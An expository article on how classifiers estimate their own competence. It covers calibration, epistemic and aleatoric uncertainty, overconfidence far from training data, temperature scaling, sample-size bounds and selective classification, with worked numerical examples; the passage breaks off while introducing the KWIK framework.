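# Machine self-evaluation: how much experience a classifier needs before its confident labels can be trusted

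## What does it mean for a classifier to judge its own competence?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A mail filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a hospital system might sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and most give each label a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the label is right. Machine self-evaluation is the study of how a system can go beyond that number and estimate its competence, which is the chance that its answer on a particular input is good enough for the purpose. A sound estimate of competence must account for how much relevant data the system learned from. The field has no settled name, and researchers use terms such as competence estimation, self-assessment, proficiency assessment, introspection and machine self-confidence.

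### Labels, probabilities and data

The standard way to build a classifier is supervised learning. A developer supplies training data, a list of inputs paired with their correct labels, and a learning algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for one that makes few errors on the list. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the result is never more than a hypothesis. Its error on the training data is only an estimate of its error on other inputs, and the usual theory behind that estimate assumes that all the examples are drawn independently from a single source.

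Developers hold back some labelled examples to test a classifier's accuracy. Once in use, the classifier meets operational data, which normally arrives without labels. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, note that nobody can compute the error on an operational input, because doing so requires the true label. They add that the tidy datasets used for testing often differ significantly from real-world data. A difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift.

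A neural network typically gives every category a raw score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the final values are positive and add up to 1. The category with the largest value becomes the label, and that value is the classifier's *conviction*. The calculation doesn't include the number of training examples that resemble the input, so conviction can be 0.9 whether there are thousands or none. A label with high conviction can also be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image network mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83.14% and the other as "stone wall" at 87.63%.

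One test of a classifier's self-judgment is *calibration*, or how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the labels it gives 90% probability are right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured calibration in older and newer networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence, but the newest networks they tested were underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.094. Rescaling all the raw scores by one constant cut the gap to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, every correction they tried left another network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without correction.

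Calibration is a property of a classifier and a body of data together, and it is an average over that data. Suppose a classifier reports 0.9 for everything, and is right 95 times in 100 on common inputs but only 45 times in 100 on a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Nine in ten labels are right overall, so the calibration is perfect, but on the rare kind the classifier is right only half as often as it reports. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case. The average over all patients is less useful to her.

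### Conviction and experience

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both label a scan "benign" with a conviction of 0.9. Their developers find the labelled training examples most similar to the scan, retrain each classifier without them, and check how it labels them. A gets nine of its ten examples right, and B gets 900 of its 1,000. Both accuracies match the reported 0.9, but the classifiers differ in *experience*, which is how many training examples bear on this input and how close to it they lie.

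Bayes' rule puts a figure on the difference. Let *p* be a classifier's unknown accuracy on inputs of this sort, and start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *k* correct labels in *n* cases, the updated (posterior) distribution of *p* has mean and standard deviation

*m* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)  and  √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3)).

The mean is 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.01. The chance that true accuracy on such scans is below 0.8 is roughly one in three for A and practically nil for B. A different prior would shift A's figures noticeably and B's hardly at all, because A's are based on only ten cases.

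If someone must act on one label right now, only the mean matters, not the spread, because the mean equals the probability that the label is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian argument against separating sources of uncertainty. They answer that a decision-maker can often refuse or delay the decision, or collect more data, and then it helps to know that more data would change the estimate. The spread also matters to anyone who uses the same classifier many times. Over the next 1,000 similar scans, A should make about 167 errors, give or take 104, and B about 101, give or take 13.

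A similar pair of records appears in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the announcement of a research programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency. A rider has to choose between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times; the other has 99% accuracy over fewer than 100 tries. The announcement leaves the choice open. The arithmetic above favours the car with the shorter record, even after a discount for its limited experience. A record of 98 successes in 99 tries would give a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.014, which is small compared with the gap between the two cars.

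That conclusion assumes that the earlier nights were like tonight. If all 99 tries took place in drizzle on well-lit streets, the count is a poor guide to a downpour on a dark road. Similarly, a large training dataset can have poor *coverage*, meaning that it represents little of the range of possible inputs.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or overlap between classes, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples are a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but looking up the answer can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

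A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows for certain that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and regards every bias as equally likely gets the same answer, because the standard calculation averages over the possible biases. The distinction is useful in medicine, since a doctor who knows that the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the disease can consult the literature or a colleague before deciding. Senge and colleagues also point out that this ignorance depends on the kinds of boundary the classifier can draw between classes, as well as on the amount of data. A few examples may settle how to label a new point if the boundary must be a straight line, but can leave the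 label open if the boundary may curve.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. The textbook account, in which more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, is a fair first approximation. In Young's example, inputs are of two kinds, 0 and 1. All the training data is of kind 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit determines the label of every kind 1 input. A million more examples of kind 0 leave the label of a kind 1 input exactly as uncertain as before, while one labelled example of kind 1 settles it. The uncertainty is plainly a lack of knowledge, but more of the same data cannot remove it, so the learner needs data that covers kind 1.

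Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given description of the inputs. Two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object may separate cleanly once it has a second.

Specialists also disagree about what the two terms measure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner whose data has ruled out all but two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal here if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to minimal if it is defined by how many models remain plausible. A third definition depends on how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify. In practice, estimates of the two uncertainties are often strongly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues that found rank correlations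 between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The distinction is useful for thinking about causes of error, but it would be unwise to assume that a classifier's two uncertainty estimates each track a separate cause.

### A definition of competence

Rajendran and LeVine wanted a definition that would fit users with different ideas of what counts as a mistake. It starts from an error function *E*, which compares the truth about an input *x*, written *f*(*x*), with the classifier's output *f̂*(*x*) and returns a number that is zero or larger. The user then sets a tolerance δ. The classifier's *competence* at *x* is the probability that its error there falls below the tolerance:

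P( *E*(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*)) < δ | *x*, *f̂* ).

The user also sets a second number, ε, which Rajendran and LeVine call a risk threshold. The classifier is "δ-ε competent" at *x* if the probability above is greater than ε. A smaller δ sets a stricter standard of accuracy, and a larger ε requires a higher probability of meeting it.

Ordinary confidence is a special case of competence. If the error is 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong, then for any tolerance between 0 and 1, the error is below the tolerance exactly when the label is right. Competence is then the probability that the label is right, which is the usual definition of confidence. Conviction differs from confidence in this sense because it is a number the classifier outputs, which may be a bad estimate of that probability.

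With other error functions, competence can differ more from confidence. A bird classifier that splits its probability evenly between two species of gull has a confidence of about one half in either label. If a user only needs the family, they could set the error at 1 for the wrong gull and 10 for anything that is not a gull, with a tolerance of 2, and the same output would count as highly competent. An error function can also be stricter than right-or-wrong. Cross-entropy, a common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. With a tolerance of 0.2, which Rajendran and LeVine use in one experiment, the true label must receive a probability of more than about 0.82, so a correct label at 0.7 counts as a failure. If the true category is missing from the classifier's list, they set the error to infinity. A classifier whose only labels are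 cat and dog therefore has zero competence on a picture of an airplane, whatever the tolerance.

The true label is unknown when a classifier is in use, so a system can only estimate its competence. Rajendran and LeVine propose the ALICE score as an estimator. They require an estimator to give only a single probability, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Classifier A, which got nine out of ten right, has an estimated competence of 0.83. It would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though there is a one-in-three chance that its long-run accuracy on such inputs is below 0.8. A cautious user could raise the threshold, ε, or require the lower end of the plausible range to pass it too.

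### Earlier work

Before this definition, Kukar and Kononenko (2002) had already suggested, in *Reliable Classifications with Machine Learning*, that a lack of reliability ratings for single predictions might explain why medicine and other fields made so little use of classifiers that outperformed their experts. They defined the reliability of a classification as the estimated probability that it is correct. To estimate it, they trained a classifier, had it label a new example, added the example to the training data with that label, then retrained the classifier and had it label the example again. The less the output probabilities change, the better the label fits what the classifier had already learned. Kukar and Kononenko turned the size of the change, *J*, into a score of 2 to the power −*J*. They noticed a flaw in this score. A classifier that gives every input the same label, like a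 physician who diagnoses every patient as ill, never changes its output, so all its labels look perfectly reliable. They therefore multiplied the score by an estimate, from tests on held-out training examples, of how often the classifier is right when it assigns that label. They tried the method on 14 problems with six learning algorithms.

Researchers in military imaging came to the problem separately. Richards, Bow and Bray (2003), who worked on automatic target recognition (ATR) in radar images at Sandia National Laboratories, complained in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that the need for a clear confidence measure had "generally been overlooked or ignored". Twenty years later, in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), Richards still called the subject understudied and often neglected. Between those two papers, Blasch (2020) argued in *Self-proficiency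 assessment for ATR systems* that outside reviews of such systems need an internal counterpart, and DARPA ran the now-finished programme behind the two-car example. The programme's summary, *CAML*, lists "the completeness of their training relative to a given task" among the things that learning systems could not communicate. Roboticists have also taken up machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat it in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* as a form of reasoning about one's own reasoning. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir describe self-assessment as an emerging field in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

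*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) measures experience directly. It describes driving scenes by the patterns they contain, such as a roundabout or a vehicle ahead, and counts how often the same combination occurs in the training data. It caps this count at a number chosen as sufficient, divides it by that number, and multiplies the result by one minus a score for the scene's complexity. A busy intersection therefore needs more examples than an empty straight road to get the same rating. The rating is between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't make it a probability of acceptable error, so it is not competence in Rajendran and LeVine's sense.

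### Three questions that look alike

Methods in this field address at least three questions: whether a particular label is right, how accurate the system is on today's data as a whole, and whether its training data contains anything similar to a particular input. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another.

*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) describes a biologist who has a trained classifier and wants to know its overall accuracy on a pile of new, unlabelled data. She should not trust the published accuracy, because a small change in her lighting may have made the classifier useless, and checking every label by hand would defeat the purpose of having it. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports such a decline in a model built on Telegram data, whose error rate rose from 0.13 to 0.35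 within months. If a classifier gave the correct probability that each of its labels was right, the average of those probabilities would be its expected accuracy. But knowing that about a third of today's labels are wrong does not reveal which ones.

An input's similarity to the training data doesn't determine whether a classifier will label it correctly. A classifier trained on handwritten letters may also read typed ones well, even though they are unfamiliar. It can mislabel a familiar input if the classes overlap at that point. Accuracy can also fall unnoticed when inputs still look familiar but their correct labels have changed, as when spammers adopt a phrase that used to mark honest messages.

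Developers often treat low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confuses doubt about which label to choose with doubt about whether any of the labels applies. A cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. ImageNet photographs that show several objects, meanwhile, produce high uncertainty even though they come from the same source as the training images. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks using scores computed from their outputs, with each cut-off set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

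## Why can a classifier be certain about inputs it has never seen anything like?

A classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far an input lies from the boundary between two categories. Inputs unlike any of the training data can lie very far from that boundary, and many classifiers then assign one category a probability close to 1.

### From scores to probabilities

*Softmax* is the usual name for the calculation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. A category *k* with the raw score *z*ₖ gets the probability

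*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Only the differences between scores affect the result. With two categories, scores of 12 and 10 give the first a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 2 and 0. An unfamiliar input might lower both scores equally because it has few features of either category, but the probabilities would show no trace of it.

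For two categories, the formula simplifies to σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the first score minus the second. The boundary is the set of inputs where *d* = 0 and each category gets a probability of one half. In the simplest classifiers, *d* is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, so it is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary. The training examples determine the weights, but the classifier doesn't use them again when it labels a new input.

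Suppose a classifier has a single feature, *x*, and gives the first category a probability of σ(2*x*). All its training examples have *x* between −1 and 1. At *x* = 1, the edge of the data, the probability is 0.88. At *x* = 10, where the classifier has no data, the probability is more than 0.99999999.

Nothing in the training data supports that last figure. A second classifier could match the first between −1 and 1 and then hold the probability at 0.88 for every larger *x*. A third could return it gradually to 0.5. All three fit the training data equally well, so the near-certainty at *x* = 10 comes entirely from the assumption that the score keeps rising in a straight line. That assumption is sensible if *x* is the size of a tumour and larger tumours are more often malignant, since an enormous one probably is too. But if *x* is a thermometer reading, a value ten times beyond the usual range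 probably means the thermometer is broken.

Training tends to make the line steeper. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. With one feature and every example on the correct side of zero, σ(4*x*) always has a lower loss than σ(2*x*), and the steeper curve raises the confidence at *x* = 1 from 0.88 to 0.98. Guo and colleagues observed this in a network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities for those images got worse.

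### Networks far from their data

A neural network can draw much more complicated boundaries than this, but in many networks those boundaries are made of straight pieces. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data in almost every direction. That is, for almost any input *x* and any ε above zero, there is a multiplier α for which the network gives some category a probability of at least 1 − ε at α*x*.

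The proof multiplies an input *x* by a growing factor α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, the score of category *k* is α*s*ₖ + *a*ₖ, where the slope *s*ₖ depends on the line's direction. The category with the largest slope gains a lead over every other category that grows linearly with α, and softmax converts this lead into a probability that approaches 1.

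The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and the usual pooling operations. It requires that no two categories have identical weights in the same region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The "almost" excludes directions in which two slopes are exactly equal. Many newer networks, including most transformers, contain smooth units and normalisation layers, so the proof does not apply to them as it stands.

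It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network gave some label 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they then forced the pixels back into the 0 to 1 range, at least 98.7% of the images still received confidence above 95%. Even without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network was fairly confident on unfamiliar images. Its average confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on noise, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

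Softmax alone is not to blame. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes a bump to the scores that fades with distance. A one-feature version with examples at 1 and −1 might use

*d* = 2(exp(−(*x* − 1)²) − exp(−(*x* + 1)²)).

This gives 0.88 at *x* = 1, like the straight-line classifier, but at *x* = 10 it gives 0.5 to more than thirty decimal places. Hein and colleagues proved that every network of this type assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes once an input is far enough from all the training examples. They called achieving a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

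As a partial remedy, they trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the variation of each image that made the network most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in the same style but of other things, stayed at 0.76. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45. This training helps least with unfamiliar images that look much like the familiar ones, which are probably the ones a system will meet most often.

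### What recalibration can and cannot fix

The most common correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by one constant, the temperature *T*, before softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence in its labels, and one below 1 raises it. The scores stay in the same order, so the labels do not change. The developer chooses *T* to minimise the loss on a calibration set of labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues made the method popular in machine learning, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

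Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data for such a simple method. Guo and colleagues measured its effect on expected calibration error. They grouped labels by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For one network with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the error from 16.5% to 1.3%. However, they assumed that the calibration set and the test set came from the same source.

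Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant temperature does little to reduce its confidence far from the data. In the one-feature classifier, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at *x* = 1 from 0.88 to 0.73 but leaves it at 0.99995 at *x* = 10. A temperature of 10 would lower the confidence at *x* = 10 to 0.88, but it would also lower it to 0.55 at *x* = 1, where there is data. The same problem applies to any ReLU network that meets the theorem's conditions, because the top score's lead still grows without limit after division by a constant.

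Temperature scaling also corrects only an average. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the fitted temperature, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected under the classifier's own probabilities. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so temperature scaling can produce a classifier like the one described earlier, which reports 0.9 for everything but is right on 95% of common inputs and only 45% of a rare kind. Suppose a two-category classifier with those accuracies first reports 0.98 for everything, and the rare kind makes up a tenth of its calibration set. The best temperature, about 1.77, lowers every conviction to 0.90, and the measured calibration error falls to zero. If the rare kind later makes up half of the operational data, accuracy will fall to 70% while the average conviction stays at 90%.

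A calibration set can also be so small that the classifier makes no mistakes on it. Mattei and Loureiro note that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which sets every confidence score to 1. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing. However, the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested need temperatures below 1 to correct them.

Calibrating each predicted label separately, as Salamon, Salamon and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities*, is one way to uncover a hidden group. Their main example is PhANNs, a program that sorts proteins from bacteria-infecting viruses into 11 classes. Only 7% of the test proteins it labelled "minor capsid" belonged to that class. An overall accuracy figure would barely reflect this, because almost 30,000 of the roughly 46,800 test proteins fell into a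 single catch-all class. Separate calibration leaves less data for each label, however. Salamon and colleagues drew calibration curves for handwritten digits from two independent test sets with about 1,000 examples of each digit, and the two sets of curves differed visibly through chance alone. The method also does not help with a rare group that shares its predicted label with a common one, or that is missing from the test set.

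### Averaging over possible boundaries

Correcting the final probabilities cannot restore information about the training data, so another option is to choose a classifier that uses this information from the start. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues compared seven classifiers commonly used in robotics. They called a classifier *introspective* if it is confident when it is right and highly uncertain when it is wrong.

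The seven classifiers calculate probabilities differently. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories, then converts an input's distance from it into a probability. LogitBoost combines many weak classifiers into one boundary and converts distance into probability in a similar way. A Gaussian process classifier averages over all the boundaries that fit the training data, weighted by how plausible each is. A random forest counts the votes of several hundred decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data.

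Grimmett and colleagues trained all seven classifiers to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, with 200 images of each, and each classifier labelled a further 400 images perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on five other kinds of road sign, for which neither label could be right. They repeated this 40 times for each kind of sign, with freshly drawn training and test images. They measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when a classifier is certain and 1 when it gives each label a probability of one half. Giving one label a probability of 0.65 corresponds to an entropy of 0.93, 0.88 to about 0.53, and 0.993 to 0.06.

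| Classifier | Lowest average entropy among the five unseen signs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, linear | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian process, non-linear | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Informative vector machine (a faster approximation to a Gaussian process) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 0.41 | 0.64 |
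| LogitBoost | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The Gaussian processes and the random forest were usually the least certain about signs they had not been trained on, while LogitBoost was almost completely certain about all of them. Perfect scores on familiar signs did not reveal this difference.

The one-feature classifier shows why averaging helps. Suppose the training data leaves the slope uncertain, with plausible values normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Averaged over those slopes, the probability at *x* = 10 is 0.975, compared with more than 0.99999999 for the single slope of 2. It can't pass 0.977 however large *x* becomes, because about 2.3% of the plausible slopes are negative and favour the other label. But 0.975 is still higher than the confidence anywhere in the training data, because every classifier in the average has a linear boundary. The non-linear Gaussian process can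 do better because its score normally returns to zero far from all the examples, which brings the probability back to one half. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks apply averaging to larger models.

A classifier will give an unseen sign low confidence only if its measure of distance places the sign far from the training examples, and Grimmett and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee this. In one run, the classifier labelled a 70 km/h limit sign more confidently than any other unseen sign, which they attribute to its resemblance to the "lorries prohibited" sign.

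A corrigendum later withdrew the original conclusion that averaging classifiers also make better decisions. That conclusion rested on simulated driving choices, where missing a pedestrian or a traffic light could be penalized up to ten million times as heavily as stopping for nothing, and the support vector machines accumulated enormous penalties. A software setting had kept the support vector machines from returning most probabilities below 0.0025 and had moved some of those values almost to zero, which made certain mistakes look far too confident. With the setting fixed, the classifiers' decisions no longer differed consistently. No classifier was reliably introspective on all three sets of images, which showed traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. The random forest avoided heavily penalized errors only by being unsure of everything. The results for unseen signs still stand as evidence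 about confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show which classifiers make better decisions.

### Calibration of newer classifiers under shift

Grimmett and colleagues did not test deep networks. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of deep networks under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes its results as showing that accuracy and calibration both get worse as the data shifts.

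That is no longer true of every image classifier. Hekler and colleagues tested six networks on 97 altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. On one set of new photographs, gathered in the same way as the originals, the calibration error of the older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. The newer networks started out underconfident, and shifted data raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled. The networks had not become better at judging unfamiliar images. Recalibration can therefore backfire, because it removes the initial underconfidence and the shift then pushes confidence above accuracy.

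The newer networks lost their advantage when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to recognise skin lesions and then corrupted the images. Calibration error again rose with classification error, in both newer and older designs. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than from the design of the networks.

Larger comparisons also suggest that pretraining helps. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or a new way of staining tissue. Classifiers adapted from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted data. For single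 classifiers, temperature scaling worked better under shift when the calibration set also included some unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary examples. This often increased calibration error on familiar data, as one might expect when the same temperature is used for both. Adjusting the temperature for each input according to its distance from known examples had mixed results.

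Some current systems have small calibration errors even on shifted images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that a model that matches pictures with verbal descriptions had an average calibration error of 3.9% on four shifted versions of ImageNet, and 2.0% after a new method of tuning. Errors can be much larger on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model had a calibration error of 40.0% under cloud, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 40.3%. Replacing the model's final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, so Gaussian processes, which did well on unseen road signs, can also help a modern network.

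Text classifiers show the same weakness. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two sizes of the language model Qwen3 after fine-tuning and temperature scaling. Calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on familiar kinds of text and between 0.08 and 0.17 on new subjects. On one set of customers' questions to a bank, the smaller model chose the right category only 19% of the time, yet its calibration error was 0.11. Its confidence had fallen nearly as far as its accuracy, which is useful to know but does not make the labels more accurate.

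Even a trivial change to the text can worsen a classifier's calibration. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), capitalising the text cut a classifier's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text reduced this error to 0.169. A correction fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, but fitting it requires correct labels for the new data, which a system in use seldom has.

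## How many training examples are enough, and how widely must they be spread?

If a finished classifier labels 300 test examples without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. A learner may need only a similar number of training examples to find a rule that is usually right. Guaranteeing that every label is right can take millions of examples, and for some problems no number is enough. All these figures are for examples that come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will label, so their spread matters as well as their number.

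### Counting examples

A finished classifier with a true error rate of *e* has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of making no errors in *n* independent checks. If it makes none, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5%. The bound is 26% for 10 checks and 1% for 300. Beyond about 30 checks it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a classifier errs less than once in a million inputs would take about three million checks without an error.

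The checked examples must be a random sample of the inputs that the bound should cover, and the developer must not have trained the classifier on them. A classifier that has memorised its training examples makes no errors on them, even if it makes many on other inputs.

Training examples can support a similar bound if it allows for the learner's freedom to choose. Suppose a learner has a fixed set *H* of candidate rules and picks one that fits all *m* of its training examples. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A single bad rule fits all the examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad rule in the set fits them all is therefore at most |*H*| exp(−ε*m*), where |*H*| is the number of rules. This chance is no more than δ if

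*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

A learner with 20 yes-or-no settings has 2²⁰ rules to choose from, slightly more than a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, it needs 338 examples. Testing a single rule fixed in advance would take 60, in line with the rule of three. Each doubling of the number of rules adds only about 14 examples.

The formula requires relatively few examples for a million rules, but a neural network can represent vastly more rules than that. One with a million 32-bit weights could represent up to 2 to the power 32,000,000 rules, for which the formula gives about 444 million examples. Networks often learn well from far fewer, because the formula gives enough examples for the worst case, which can be many more than a network needs.

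The bound holds if the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the later inputs, the set of rules was fixed before the learner saw the examples, and at least one rule fits them all. For infinite sets of rules, such as all straight-line boundaries, similar bounds use the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three.

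Like calibration, the bound concerns an average, so a classifier with an error rate below 5% could still mislabel every member of a group that makes up 4% of the inputs.

### Labelling only what the data settles

A more cautious learner could label only the inputs for which its training data determines the answer, and pass the rest to a person. Declining to label an input is called *abstention*, and the share of inputs that the learner labels is its *acceptance rate*.

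El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed the strictest version of this idea. Their learner starts with a set of candidate rules and keeps every rule that fits all the training examples (the version space). It labels an input if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains. If the starting set includes the true rule and every training label is correct, the true rule stays in the version space, so any unanimous label must be right.

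Suppose every candidate rule has the form "positive if *x* is at least *t*". The training data has negative examples up to 4 and positive ones from 7 upwards, so *t* could be any number above 4 and up to 7. All these rules label 3 negative and 8 positive, but some label 5 positive and others label it negative. The learner therefore abstains between 4 and 7. A thousand more examples below 4 would not change this, but one negative example at 6 would shrink the gap by two thirds. If the *m* training examples are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the gap contains on average at most 2/(*m* + 1) of future inputs, which is 10% for 19 examples and 1% for 199.

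Most systems that abstain instead refuse to label an input when their confidence falls below a cut-off. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which removes inputs close to the boundary, from novelty rejection, which removes inputs far from the training data. The unanimous learner does not quite do either. It labels 1,000 as positive even if its largest example is 9, because every threshold rule that fits its examples gives that answer. If the true rule is a threshold, abstaining would withhold a correct label.

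El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can label more inputs than this one. They also found how much data it needs. For a finite set of rules, and at least as many possible inputs as rules, the acceptance rate is at least

1 − (1/*m*)(|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of rules now enters directly, where the earlier bound had only its logarithm. With 2²⁰ rules, a guarantee that the learner will label 95% of inputs takes about 14.5 million examples, compared with 338 for a learner that labels everything and may be wrong 5% of the time. The reason is that a single dissenting rule is enough to block a label. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, apart from a constant factor, nobody can improve on this guarantee for finite sets in general.

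For some infinite sets of candidate boundaries, no amount of data is enough. In one example, the two categories lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. For each category, the region where all the lines that fit the training data agree has training points as its corners and touches the arc only at those points. A new point almost certainly falls elsewhere on the arc, so the learner keeps abstaining on practically every input. This arrangement is contrived, and if the data instead comes from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the guaranteed acceptance rate approaches 1 as the examples accumulate.

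For straight-line boundaries, a program can apply the strategy without listing the rules. It adds the new input to the training data as a positive example and checks whether a line can still separate the two categories, then repeats the check with the input as a negative example. If a line can separate them in both cases, the training data are consistent with either label.

### Answering "I don't know"

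*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that receive inputs one at a time. In its framework, KWIK, the inputs can arrive in any order, including the worst possible one. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then receives the correct answer. A single answer outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.

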